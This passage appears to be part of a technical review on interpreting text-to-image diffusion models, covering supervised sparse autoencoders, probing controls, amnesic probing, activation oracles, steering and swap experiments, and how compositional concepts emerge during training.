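El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, use the labels from the start. They list the concepts, such as "blond hair", "on horseback" and "holding a gun", and give each one a block of ten numbers. For a given prompt, the blocks of the concepts it mentions are switched on and all the others are zero. Training adjusts the numbers in the blocks and a decoder matrix $W_2$ until the decoder reproduces the prompts' embeddings $X$:

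$$L = \lVert X - W_2\,\sigma(Y)\rVert$$

Each column of $Y$ holds the blocks for one prompt, and $\sigma$ is a simple function such as ReLU. The labels determine which entries are zero, so the method needs neither a sparsity penalty nor an encoder.

This is simpler than it looks. A concept's block contains the same ten numbers in every prompt that mentions the concept, so the decoder always turns it into the same vector $v_k$. The reconstruction is just a sum over the concepts present:

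$$\hat x = \sum_{k \in S} v_k$$

Suppose training gives "brunette" the vector (1, 2), "blond" (3, 0) and "on horseback" (0, 4). Adding the vectors gives (1, 6) for a brunette on horseback, and replacing "brunette" with "blond" gives (3, 4). In effect, the method fits one direction per concept, much like a mean difference that adjusts for the other listed concepts. One number per block can already produce any vector $v_k$, so longer blocks don't let this version represent anything new, although El Harzli and colleagues suggest they might separate concepts more finely. They also describe a version with an encoder, which would let a block vary from prompt to prompt, but they haven't trained it.

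The experiment used about 1,500 prompts and the T5 text encoder of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, which represents each prompt with about 1.3 million numbers. Training took 12 minutes on one GPU. The diffusion model only generated the images, so the experiment tests concepts in the text encoder's output, not in the denoiser.

The main test used combinations missing from the training prompts. In some settings, such as riding a horse, the prompts included brunettes with blue eyes but no blondes with blue eyes. Swapping the hair blocks produced the missing combination. El Harzli and colleagues inspected more than 50 images and found the correct hair colour in all of them. They acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case, that edits sometimes changed other parts of the picture, and that they have not compared the method with established editors.

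Leakage can also happen here. In one of their examples, the girl on horseback is riding "across a plain". If every prompt about riding mentioned a plain but "plain" was not on the list, the vector for riding would include the landscape.

### Concepts missing from the list

El Harzli and colleagues say that their model can edit only concepts on a predefined list and can't discover new ones, and that writing a list of thousands by hand may be impractical. They suggest that vision-language models could automate the work. CASL can add a concept with a new pair of texts, but only if CLIP captures their meaning.

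A generator with a short list of named concepts still has to represent everything else in the picture. If it has no unnamed variables, it can't control the rest of the picture through the bottleneck, and training strongly favors leaking that information through the named variables. If it has unnamed variables, the impossibility result applies again to them. Naming 40 facial attributes fixes 40 variables but doesn't determine how the model should organize the others.

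Some names are also too vague to define a concept precisely. He and colleagues report that their four classifiers recovered the attribute labels in a collection of celebrity photographs with 91 to 98 percent accuracy for eyeglasses but only 62 to 64 percent for an oval face. These figures average the accuracy on faces with and without the attribute, so guessing would give 50 percent. Inconsistent labelling is a likely reason for the low accuracy on oval faces. A variable trained on such labels would match the annotators' habits, which may differ from what other people mean by "oval". A separate test is still needed after training to check whether a concept matches human judgement.

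### The effect on image quality

Constraining a generator might also make its pictures worse. The best measurements come from Preechakul and colleagues, who compared their model with an ordinary diffusion model that had the same U-Net settings but no semantic code. They trained a second, smaller diffusion model to generate the codes for new pictures. The table gives the FID scores, where lower is better.

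| Training images | Ordinary, 10 steps | With semantic code, 10 steps | Ordinary, 100 steps | With semantic code, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 29.6 | 20.8 | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| Horses | 22.2 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| Bedrooms | 13.7 | 10.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Celebrity faces | 16.4 | 12.9 | 5.8 | 5.3 |

The semantic code improved every result except the one for horses at 100 steps. It helped most when there were few steps, probably because a denoiser given the general content of the picture has less to infer from the noise.

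These figures show that a diffusion model can represent meaning separately without producing worse images. They don't show whether naming the contents of that representation would reduce image quality, because the encoder could put whatever reduced the loss into those 512 numbers. A concept loss restricts what the encoder can store, and the effect on quality should depend on how well the chosen concepts describe the images. CASL and the supervised autoencoder avoid this problem by leaving the diffusion model's weights unchanged. But they give up the strongest promise of this view, because a denoiser trained without the named variables need not organize its computation around them.

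## Whether information that can be read is also used

A linear probe can find a concept in activations that have no influence on the picture, because it only needs activations that vary with the concept. Later layers may use that variation, or it may be a by-product of some other calculation.

A hypothetical layer has two activations, which are both 1 when the main object will be near and −1 when it will be far. Later layers draw the object near if some total is positive and far if it is negative. The table shows what five tests would find for an object that would normally be far, depending on what goes into the total.

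| Test | Total is the first activation | Total is the sum of both | Total uses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe the second activation | 100% correct | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Set the second to 0 | far | far | far |
| Set both to 0 | undecided | undecided | far |
| Add 3 to the second | far | near | far |
| Replace both with values from a "near" run | near | near | far |

The probe is perfect in all three networks, so its score can't tell them apart.

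We learn more from removal, but a negative result is hard to interpret. Setting the second activation to 0 changes nothing even in the network that uses it, because the first activation holds a copy. If removal does change the picture, the picture depended on something in the removed part, but that part may contain more than the concept.

Steering can reveal a dependence that removal misses. In the middle network, adding 3 to the second activation gives (−1, 2) and brings the object near. But this layer never produces (−1, 2) by itself, so the result shows that later layers are sensitive to the activation, but not how much they rely on it at ordinary values. If steering fails, the direction may be wrong, the change may be too small, or later layers may restore the original value from elsewhere.

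Swapping activations between two generations avoids invented values, because the model produced every number. Suppose an object is near in one run and far in the other, and activations from the near run replace those in the far run. If the object then appears near, the swapped activations were enough to produce the difference in depth. Otherwise, the difference depends on other activations. The swap also transfers everything else that differs between the runs, so it isolates depth only if they are otherwise alike. The mixture of old and new activations can still be one that the model never produces.

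### Ruling out the probe's own contribution

Before intervening, an experimenter should check how much of a probe's success is due to the probe itself. One way is to train the same kind of probe on an untrained network. If it scores about as well, training the network did little to make the concept easier to read. A much higher score on the trained network shows that training helped, but not that later layers use the information.

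Another check trains probes on meaningless labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied the language model ELMo with probes that assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a verb, and trained the same kinds of probe on those tags. A probe can predict the random tags only by memorizing words. They defined *selectivity* as a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

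| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real part-of-speech tags, and it learns the random tags almost as well as the real ones. Its 97.3 percent accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how ELMo organizes parts of speech.

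*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation itself encodes the property. But in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the random tags dropped substantially when the probes read a language model with random weights, so memorization also depends on how easily the activations identify each word. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. Selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same activations.

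A similar control for a diffusion model would give each kind of object a random label, such as one label for dogs and chairs and another for cats and lamps, and test the probe on new pictures. Shuffling the labels picture by picture is an easier test to pass, because no probe can predict shuffled labels on pictures it hasn't seen.

A probe can pass both checks and still read a cue that only accompanies the concept. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, tested this with the direction from which a camera views a scene. The rendered scenes contained a red and a blue sphere, and as the camera moved, the renderer adjusted it to keep both spheres' centres at the same pixels. Ding fitted linear readouts to the activations of several models. For comparison, a small neural network estimated the direction from measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows alone. The table gives the average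 error in degrees for camera positions close to those used for fitting and for positions well outside that range. Random guessing gives an average error of 90 degrees.

| What the readout receives | Close to fitted positions | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α activations | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 activations | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium activations | 6.5 | 22.3 |
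| Measured outlines and shadows | 2.4 | 63.4 |

Near the fitted positions, a few measurements did as well as the activations, so a standard probing test could not have distinguished the two. Outside the fitted range, the activations did much better, but this advantage depended on simple scenes. For PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, the error outside the range rose to 68 degrees with cylinders and 94 degrees with scanned household objects.

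### Depth and foreground objects in Stable Diffusion

Chen and colleagues applied linear probes to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then intervened on the same model. They started with 1,000 images and discarded those that were offensive or distorted, or that lacked depth or a recognizable main object. Of the remaining 617, they used 246 to train the probes and 371 to test them. Two existing models provided the labels. TRACER outlines the most noticeable object, and MiDaS estimates relative depth at every pixel.

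The *Dice coefficient* measures how well two outlines $A$ and $B$ match:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If two regions each cover 100 cells and share 85, their Dice coefficient is 0.85. Their intersection over union is 85/115, or 0.74, so Dice scores look better than the scores in studies that report intersection over union. For depth, Chen and colleagues used the *root mean squared error* (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error across pixels. Errors of 0.3 and 0.4 at two pixels give an RMSE of 0.35. MiDaS estimates relative depth rather than distance in metres, so an RMSE is informative only when compared with another RMSE.

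| Activations | Step of 15 | Dice, main object | RMSE, depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Denoiser | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Denoiser with random weights, best result | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Most of the improvement came in the first five steps. A probe could outline the main object at step 2, when the decoded picture still looked like noise. In one picture of a hotel room, a probe recovered the layout at step 5, while MiDaS could not recover it from the partly denoised picture until step 11.

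That last comparison favours the probe, which was trained on activations from the same step at which it was tested. The comparison with the autoencoder is fairer because Chen and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's activations. At step 5 those probes found almost nothing, so linear probes could read the object's position from the denoiser earlier than from the autoencoder.

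To test whether the picture depends on this information, they shifted each object's outline by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. They kept the prompt and starting noise the same and used an optimizer to change the denoiser's activations until the frozen probe's output matched the shifted outline. They did this in the self-attention layers of the U-Net's upsampling half during the first five steps, with five target outlines for each test image.

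The median Dice coefficient between the target outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the unedited picture. The unedited score is fairly high because a large object overlaps its shifted outline. For example, a square 300 pixels wide, moved 100 pixels horizontally and vertically, has a Dice coefficient of 0.44 with its original position. In a similar experiment on depth maps, editing all the self-attention layers for three steps lowered the median RMSE from 1.02 to 0.63.

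### Optimizing activations against a probe

An optimizer that changes activations to satisfy a probe might find a trick that has little to do with how the model works. The mathematics of a linear probe limits this risk. For the activations $h$ at one position, the gradient of the probe's loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = (p - y)\,(w_{\text{object}} - w_{\text{background}})$$

Here $p$ is the probe's probability for "object", $y$ is 1 inside the target outline and 0 outside it, and the two $w$ vectors are the probe's weights for the two classes. Gradient descent moves every position along the same direction, forward where the target has an object and backward where it has background. The edit is thus close to ordinary steering with a different strength at each position, but not identical, because the optimizer, Adam, rescales each entry of the gradient.

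A deep, nonlinear probe would offer many more ways to get the desired answer without moving the object. The results also depend on location. A disturbance unrelated to position might well have spoiled the picture, but there is no reason to expect that it would have moved the object toward the chosen outline.

This is good evidence that later computation responds to the probe's direction, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses this direction to place objects. The optimizer could push activations beyond their usual range, and it did so in several layers at once. Chen and colleagues compared the edits with no edit, but don't report a comparison with equally large edits in random directions. They also didn't remove the direction to see whether ordinary object placement got worse.

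### Removing what a probe has found

Language models provide a clearer example of removal. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property such as part of speech from BERT's final activations, then projected out the directions the classifier used. They repeated this with new classifiers until none did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words.

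Deleting any large part of the activations may do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Property | Linear probe | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
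| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

BERT relied on information about parts of speech, since removing it harmed the model's predictions far more than removing random directions did. Information about where phrases start was easy to read, but removing it did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used this information in earlier layers and no longer needed it. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removal, but six is a small sample.

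The result for phrases also depends on the task. In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. Phrase boundaries apparently matter a little when the task is harder.

As another check, Elazar and colleagues gave the removed property back to the model and retrained its output layer. This restored accuracy for most properties, but only to 74 percent for grammatical relations. The procedure had deleted 738 directions for that property, so it must have removed other useful information too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) therefore recommends methods that remove the target information more precisely.

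### A language model that reads activations

Probes and removal tests require someone to choose a concept and collect labels for it. Yamamoto and colleagues avoid this with the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle, a language-model readout they built for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

Each transformer block of that model outputs a 32 by 32 grid of vectors, with 1,536 numbers in each. A small convolutional network condenses the grid to 64 vectors, which replace 64 placeholder tokens in front of the question. The language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then writes an answer. Training updates the convolutional network and a set of weights added to the language model, but not the diffusion model. Yamamoto and colleagues trained separate oracles for steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28, using activations from an early, a middle and a late block.

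The 2.5 million training questions came from 500,000 generated pictures, with about five questions per picture, two about stated content and three about unstated content. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the questions and reference answers. To filter out easy questions, it tried to answer the picture-specific ones without seeing the prompt or picture, and those it guessed confidently and correctly were replaced.

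The test used 6,000 questions about 1,000 new pictures. The table gives percent accuracy at step 6, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge.

| What the answering model receives | Stated content | Unstated content |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 12.2 | 35.9 |
| Activations from other pictures | 22.2 | 37.5 |
| Blurred picture (a vision-language model) | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Correct activations (the oracle) | 55.3 | 66.6 |

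Unstated content seems easier to read at this step, but it is also easier to guess. Using activations from the correct picture rather than the wrong one adds 33 points for stated content and 29 for unstated content.

In the main evaluation, accuracy on stated content stayed about the same from step 6 to step 21, while accuracy on unstated content tended to rise. This makes sense because the prompt is an input at every step, but the model determines the unstated details during generation. On stated content, the oracle was less accurate than a language model that read the prompt, which scored about 80 to 90 percent. On unstated content, the oracle was more accurate at all three steps than a vision-language model given the prompt and the blurred picture.

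Different kinds of unstated detail became readable at different steps. After step 6, accuracy improved little for layout, lighting and viewpoint, but much more for texture, clothing, hair, colour and the exact type of an object. Most of the gain for colour and material came between steps 6 and 13, and most of the gain for the number of objects between steps 13 and 21. A low score at step 6 could mean that the information wasn't there yet or that the oracle couldn't extract it.

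### Steering with the oracle

Yamamoto and colleagues then used the oracle to change pictures. They trained a small set of added weights in the diffusion model to make the oracle more likely to give a desired answer when it read block 20 at step 6. To get pencil sketches, for example, the oracle's answer to a question about the medium had to change from "Photography" to "Pencil". A second loss term kept the oracle's answers about the subject and framing close to the originals.

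They tested eight attributes, with 32 prompts for each, against two alternatives. The first replaced the oracle with a vision-language model that received the blurred picture. The second was Concept Sliders, an earlier method that trains added weights from a pair of contrasting phrases. Stronger edits succeed more often but also alter more of the picture, so the table gives success rates at three limits on average change, measured by DreamSim, a model of perceived difference between images.

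| Method | Change up to 0.3 | Up to 0.4 | Up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model | 16% | 27% | 31% |
| Concept Sliders | 17% | 57% | 76% |
| Oracle | 41% | 68% | 81% |

The oracle's advantage is largest when the picture is allowed to change only slightly. The exact rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each method's best strength on the same prompts they used for scoring.

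They argue that an oracle relying on accidental patterns in the activations could not have steered the pictures correctly. The argument is strong because a decoder with 8 billion weights gives an optimizer many ways to produce the right answer without the right picture. But the method changes the diffusion model's own weights, so the steered network is not quite the one they set out to explain. The result shows that the oracle tracks something that shapes the picture, but not that the original model uses the activations in the way the oracle reads them.

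### Swapping components between two generations

The swapping experiment leaves the weights unchanged. Yamamoto and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from the same starting noise and from prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a red door and a blue door. They then scored 1,375 components of the network, including attention heads and feed-forward layers, by how much each contributed to the oracle's answer:

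$$\text{score} = (w_{\text{red}} - w_{\text{blue}}) \cdot \bar g$$

The vectors $w_{\text{red}}$ and $w_{\text{blue}}$ are the component's outputs in the two runs, and $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the oracle's preference for "red" over "blue" along a path between the two inputs. If the outputs differ by (2, −1) and $\bar g$ is (0.5, 0.2), the score is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × 0.2 = 0.8. The score estimates the effect of a swap without performing one.

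To check the estimates, they reran one generation of each pair, replacing the outputs of the highest-scoring components with those from the other generation at every denoising step. They tested render style, colour saturation, main subject, wetness and door colour, with 16 new pairs for each. They counted a swap as successful if the picture took on the other generation's attribute and was still recognizable as a picture.

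| How they chose the components | 4 swapped | 8 swapped | 16 swapped | 32 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.5% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 12.5% |
| Vision-language model reading the blurred picture | 32.5% | 38.8% | 58.8% | 60.0% |
| Oracle | 56.2% | 65.0% | 81.2% | 86.3% |

Swapping 32 components, about 2 percent of the total, was usually enough to transfer the attribute. The benefit of reading activations depended on the attribute. With 32 components, the oracle and the vision-language model both succeeded in 88 percent of the door-colour tests. For render style, the oracle again succeeded in 88 percent of tests, but the vision-language model succeeded in 13 percent.

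Some of the highest-scoring components affect almost everything. Feed-forward layers in the early blocks, especially block 0, ranked near the top for every attribute whose ranking Yamamoto and colleagues show. They therefore tried steering through only eight components at a time. Steering succeeded in 34 percent of images with the eight components chosen for the target attribute, 17 percent with the eight chosen for the main subject, and 8 percent with eight random ones. So the components are partly specific to the attribute.

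In the swapping test, the prompts stated every attribute, so a swap also brings over the effects of the other prompt. The test provides little evidence about how the model determines a door's colour when the prompt doesn't specify it. Swapping components between two runs with the same prompt but different starting noise would be more informative.

All the oracle results come from one diffusion model and a single training run per oracle. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the training data and also judged the answers in the main experiments. No human checked its judgements. Gemini agreed with them more than 90 percent of the time, but both models compared the answers with references that Luna had written, so if Luna misdescribed a picture, both could mark a wrong answer as correct.

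### Does the oracle show that concepts are explicit?

A decoder this powerful can succeed even if the information isn't explicit. One block supplies about 1.6 million numbers, and nobody has measured how much the oracle itself does to make the information in them explicit.

The controls don't settle whether information that can be read is also used. The oracle gave poor answers when it received activations from the wrong pictures, so it clearly uses its input, but code B from the two-activation example would pass the same check with a nonlinear reader. The comparison with the vision-language model is also uneven, because the oracle was trained on millions of examples of its unusual input, while the vision-language model was general-purpose.

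It would help to train one oracle on a diffusion model with random weights, to show what training the denoiser contributes, and another on the noisy latents themselves, to show whether the denoiser's activations make anything easier to read. Linear probes could also answer the questions that have a few fixed answers, such as whether a scene is indoors. If the probes nearly matched the oracle, those concepts would be explicit by the usual standard.

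Each oracle was most accurate near the step it was trained on. Either the format of the information changes during generation or each oracle learned a narrow way of reading it. Either way, an oracle's success at one step is not evidence that the information is encoded the same way throughout generation.

### Responding to a concept without producing it

Even a perfect linear probe may point in the wrong direction for steering. Suppose a layer's first activation is smile width plus brightness, and its second is brightness alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives smile width, so the ideal probe has weights (1, −1). But widening the smile by 1 changes the activations by (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) would widen the smile by 2 and darken the picture by 1.

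The probe needs the negative weight to cancel the brightness, but that weight has nothing to do with producing a smile. If smiling and brightness are unrelated in the data, a mean difference would give (1, 0) here. Steering with probe weights, as Zaleska and colleagues did for unstated attributes, can therefore have side effects even when the probe is accurate.

Ding's experiments on PixArt-α show a larger gap between reading and producing. As the camera moves around the two spheres, the difference between their activations at block 6 traces a curve lying mostly in a plane, and the position on the curve gives the viewing direction. Ding removed the variation in this plane from the image patches at the spheres, then tried to read the direction from later blocks.

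| Removed at block 6 | Error at block 7 | Error at last block | Change in noise prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.7° | 7.1° | 0 |
| Viewing-direction plane | 36.6° | 13.1° | 3.8 |
| Six other directions with slightly more variance | 8.8° | 8.2° | 14.3 |
| Random plane | 7.0° | 7.0° | 0.7 |

Removing the plane damaged the later readouts far more than removing six other directions did, although the six directions had a larger effect on the model's output. The plane therefore supplies much of the later blocks' information about the view, but they recover some of it from elsewhere.

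Ding next tried to rotate the view. For eight renders that the model could reproduce accurately, the method set the plane's coordinates to those of a view 90 or 180 degrees away, in 11 blocks and at every step. The spheres' material, the shadows and the ground texture changed, but the view shifted by at most 7 degrees. Another method changed the noisy latent until the readout gave the new direction, but this mostly recoloured the spheres.

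Ding argues that the rotation failed because the viewpoint also depends on the floor, shadows and background, which an edit at the spheres hardly reaches. Each run also began from a noisy latent recovered from the original render, which may have favoured the original view. Chen and colleagues edited the whole grid from the first step of a fresh generation, and their objects did move. The failed rotation therefore rules out this plane as a simple control for the view, at least at those positions, but PixArt-α may still use information about viewing direction.

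Sparse features raise a similar problem, because researchers usually name them after the images that activate them most. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) studied features in vision encoders, which analyse images rather than generate them, in *From Activation to Intervention*. Two features could respond to nearly the same images and regions but have different effects. When they changed each feature and reconstructed the image, one controlled whether a pattern was present and the other controlled how dense it was.

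They then tested whether seeing such reconstructions helps explain a feature. GPT-5.6 Terra had to predict which of two new images would activate the feature more. For bird photographs and the encoder DINOv3, adding the reconstructions to the top images raised its accuracy from 66.3 to 68.2 percent. On ImageNet, adding them lowered its accuracy from 74.7 to 71.4 percent. The reconstructions are a useful supplement for some features, but the test measures only what a feature responds to. In a diffusion model, *D-Scope* found that features chosen based on which patches activate them could change areas outside the intended region.

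### An experiment that could settle it

The best test would apply all these methods to one concept, at the same layer and step. The most informative choice would be an attribute that the prompt leaves open, such as whether "a photo of a person" shows a man or a woman, because the runs being compared would then receive the same text.

The experimenter would first find a candidate direction $v$ of length 1 from many such runs, and check that the attribute is easier to read than in an untrained network. The main test would then swap only the coordinate along that direction:

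$$h' = h_{\text{man}} + \big[(h_{\text{woman}} - h_{\text{man}})\cdot v\big]\,v$$

With $h_{\text{man}} = (1, 4)$, $h_{\text{woman}} = (3, 0)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the swap gives (3, 4), taking the first value from $h_{\text{woman}}$ and keeping the second from $h_{\text{man}}$. The new value is one the model produced itself, and every direction perpendicular to $v$ is unchanged. Since the two people may stand in different places, the experimenter could calculate the shift from averages over the grid and apply it at every position.

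If this swap usually turned the man into a woman while similar swaps along random directions didn't, the model would be using information along $v$. Setting the coordinate to its average in every run would show whether the model also depends on it. If the images still showed men and women as clearly as before, other directions would also contain this information, and the model would be using them. If neither the swap nor the removal had an effect at any layer or step, even though a probe read the attribute easily, the information along $v$ would most likely be a by-product that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues, Yamamoto and colleagues and Ding each ran some of these tests on a diffusion model, but none ran the full set on a single concept.

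## Concepts a model has learned but does not produce when prompted

A prompt can fail because the model never learned the concept, or because the model learned it but doesn't connect it with the prompt's words. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, struggles to draw a rainbow in black and white, although it can draw rainbows and can make black-and-white pictures of other things. Cognitive scientists call having an ability *competence* and using it on a particular occasion *performance*. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to image generators, and compares a model to a bilingual person who nearly always speaks one language, so that most listeners never find out about the other. (Its lead author, Core Francisco Park, is not the Park who measured noisy images with a pullback metric.)

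Nobody can say for certain which combinations of concepts appear in a training set of billions of web images. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small models trained on pictures drawn by a program, because experimenters then know every concept in the data and control how often it appears.

### Placing a bump at two coordinates

*Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?* (Liang, Fiete and Liu, 2024) uses very simple images, each 32 by 32 pixels in greyscale with one blurred spot, a Gaussian bump, at a position (x, y). A U-Net denoiser receives the two coordinates as its "prompt" and learns to draw the bump there.

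At intervals during training, they generated 500 images and recorded the activations of one layer. They avoided the narrow middle of the U-Net because its signal faded in most of their runs. To see what shape the recorded activations formed, they compressed them to three dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. Training passed through three phases:

| Phase | Shape of the activations | Pictures |
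|---|---|---|
| A | no structure | no bump, or one or more in the wrong place |
| B | roughly a two-dimensional sheet, with positions out of order | usually one bump in the wrong place |
| C | a two-dimensional sheet, with positions in order | one bump in the right place |

In phase B, the model has learned that a picture contains one bump and that pictures vary in two ways, but neighbouring points on the sheet may not be neighbours in the picture. The errors in position shrink during this phase.

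Liang and colleagues counted an image as accurate if the bump was within one pixel of its target in both coordinates. They also measured how well a linear fit could recover x and y from the activations after compressing them with UMAP. Accuracy and the quality of the fit rose together, and sooner when the training positions were closer together. So this experiment gives no sign of a model that represents position well but draws it badly. However, this result is a correlation, and because the fit used UMAP's output, it doesn't test whether position is explicit in the activations themselves.

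### Whether the model separates x from y

A model could learn position as one concept or as two, one for each coordinate. If each coordinate has 32 possible values, the model would have to learn 1,024 cases to cover every pair, but only 64 to cover each coordinate separately.

Liang and colleagues first trained a model on x positions 0.1 pixels apart and y positions 1 pixel apart, expecting it to learn x faster. Instead, the quality of the two representations rose and fell together, and the pictures were generally more accurate in y. They took this to suggest that the model may represent x and y jointly. This inference is weak, because a network can represent two concepts separately and still improve on both at the same pace, for instance if both depend on first learning to draw a clean bump.

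In a follow-up, *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used geometry instead. They point out that a flat sheet can't settle the question, because two separate lines, one for x and one for y, also combine into a flat sheet. They therefore joined opposite edges of the image, so that a bump leaving on the right returns on the left. Each coordinate then runs around a circle, and the set of all positions forms a torus.

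If a model's activations form a torus, its shape can show whether the model keeps the two coordinates, x and y, separate. On an ordinary doughnut in three dimensions, a trip around the outer edge is longer than a trip around the hole, so the distance covered by a step in one coordinate depends on the other. If each circle has its own pair of dimensions, four in total, a step in x covers the same distance whatever y is.

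The researchers concluded that the model represents x and y separately, and that this separation goes further than expected. The directions for x and y were perpendicular, and so were the directions for different values of x. The model seems to treat the x values 15, 16 and 17 somewhat like three unrelated labels. It combined familiar values of x and y well in new pairs, but it was poor at drawing a value it had never seen, even one between two familiar values.

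This helps explain why models in the first study performed well after training on data with a gap in the middle of the canvas. Every x value in the gap still appeared in training with other y values, so the models only had to recombine values they had been trained on. A person who understands position would find it just as easy to fill in the missing value between 15 and 17. A model can therefore produce new combinations while its concept of position lacks something people would consider basic.

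### Why combinations appear suddenly

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied objects that varied in shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). They trained a diffusion model on large red circles and on classes that differ from them in one property, using three binary digits instead of a text prompt. They then asked the model for combinations that were not in the training set.

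Rough shapes and sizes appeared by the fourth pass through the data, but nearly everything was still red at the tenth. Around the twentieth, the model could draw blue objects that differed from the training classes in one property. Small blue triangles, which differed in two, appeared suddenly around the fortieth.

An image of a small blue triangle is correct only if the size, colour and shape are all correct. If the model gets each property right half the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all three right with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If it gets each property right 90% of the time, that probability rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Making the model 1.8 times as reliable on each property therefore makes it nearly six times as likely to get all three right.

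Multiplying the skills' success rates assumes that the skills fail independently. If three skills each succeed 90 percent of the time, the combination succeeds 70 percent of the time if their mistakes never coincide and 90 percent if they always do. If each skill succeeds 50 percent of the time, the range is 0 to 50 percent. The combination can never succeed more often than its least reliable skill.

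Okawa and colleagues also give a formula for how this plays out over training. Suppose the model has a probability $p$ of acquiring each skill at every time step, never loses one, and acquires them independently. The probability that it has all $n$ skills after $t$ steps is

$$P(n) = \big(1 - (1-p)^t\big)^n$$

With $p = 0.1$, the probability first reaches one half after 7 steps for one skill, 15 for three and 25 for nine. The delay grows only logarithmically with the number of skills, and the probability rises more steeply for larger combinations. The researchers suggest that this accounts for part of the sudden improvement in large neural networks as they grow.

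The jumps in the paper's graphs look sudden partly because the measure multiplies the probabilities from three classifiers. Averaging them gives a much smoother curve. The product is still the right score for someone who wants a small blue triangle, but a jump in it doesn't mean that anything inside the model changed abruptly. The delay in this experiment occurred because the model was late in learning to change colour.

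Other training sets prevented the model from separating the concepts at all. When the only small objects were blue triangles, requests for small circles produced small triangles. Further training on a missing class didn't fix this, and some of the added classes overwrote what the model had already learned. But Okawa and colleagues tested the model only with ordinary inputs, so it might still be able to draw a small circle under some other input.

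### Interventions that work before prompts do

Park and colleagues tested this possibility in a similar model. They describe training in a *concept space*, with one axis for each independent concept behind the pictures. Large red circles sit at one corner and small blue circles at the opposite corner. They classified the model's outputs at each stage of training to plot its path toward the corner that matches the prompt.

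The speed of learning depends on what they call *concept signal*. Let $G$ be the process that turns a list of concept values $z$ into an image. The signal of concept $i$ is the amount by which the image changes when that value changes:

$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

Park and colleagues found that models learned a concept faster when its signal was stronger, meaning that changing the concept changed the data more. For example, in one data set, red is (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) in red, green and blue values, and blue is (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). In another, they are (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). Changing the colour moves two of the three values by 0.8 in the first set and by 0.2 in the second. A squared error therefore penalizes the wrong colour 16 times as heavily in the first set, so training corrects that mistake much more strongly.

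In their main experiment, they trained the model on large red, large blue and small red circles, then prompted it for small blue ones. At first, the outputs resembled the training class that matched the prompt on whichever concept had the stronger signal. If that was size, the model drew small red circles. As training continued, the outputs turned sharply toward small blue circles, with no unusual change in the training loss at that point.

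They saved copies of the model throughout training and tried to get small blue circles from each copy in three ways. One was the ordinary input. Another, which they call *overprompting*, exaggerated the colour in the input, for example from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95). The third was an intervention on $h$, the vector into which the network converts its input:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,h_{\text{blue}} - \beta\,h_{\text{large}}$$

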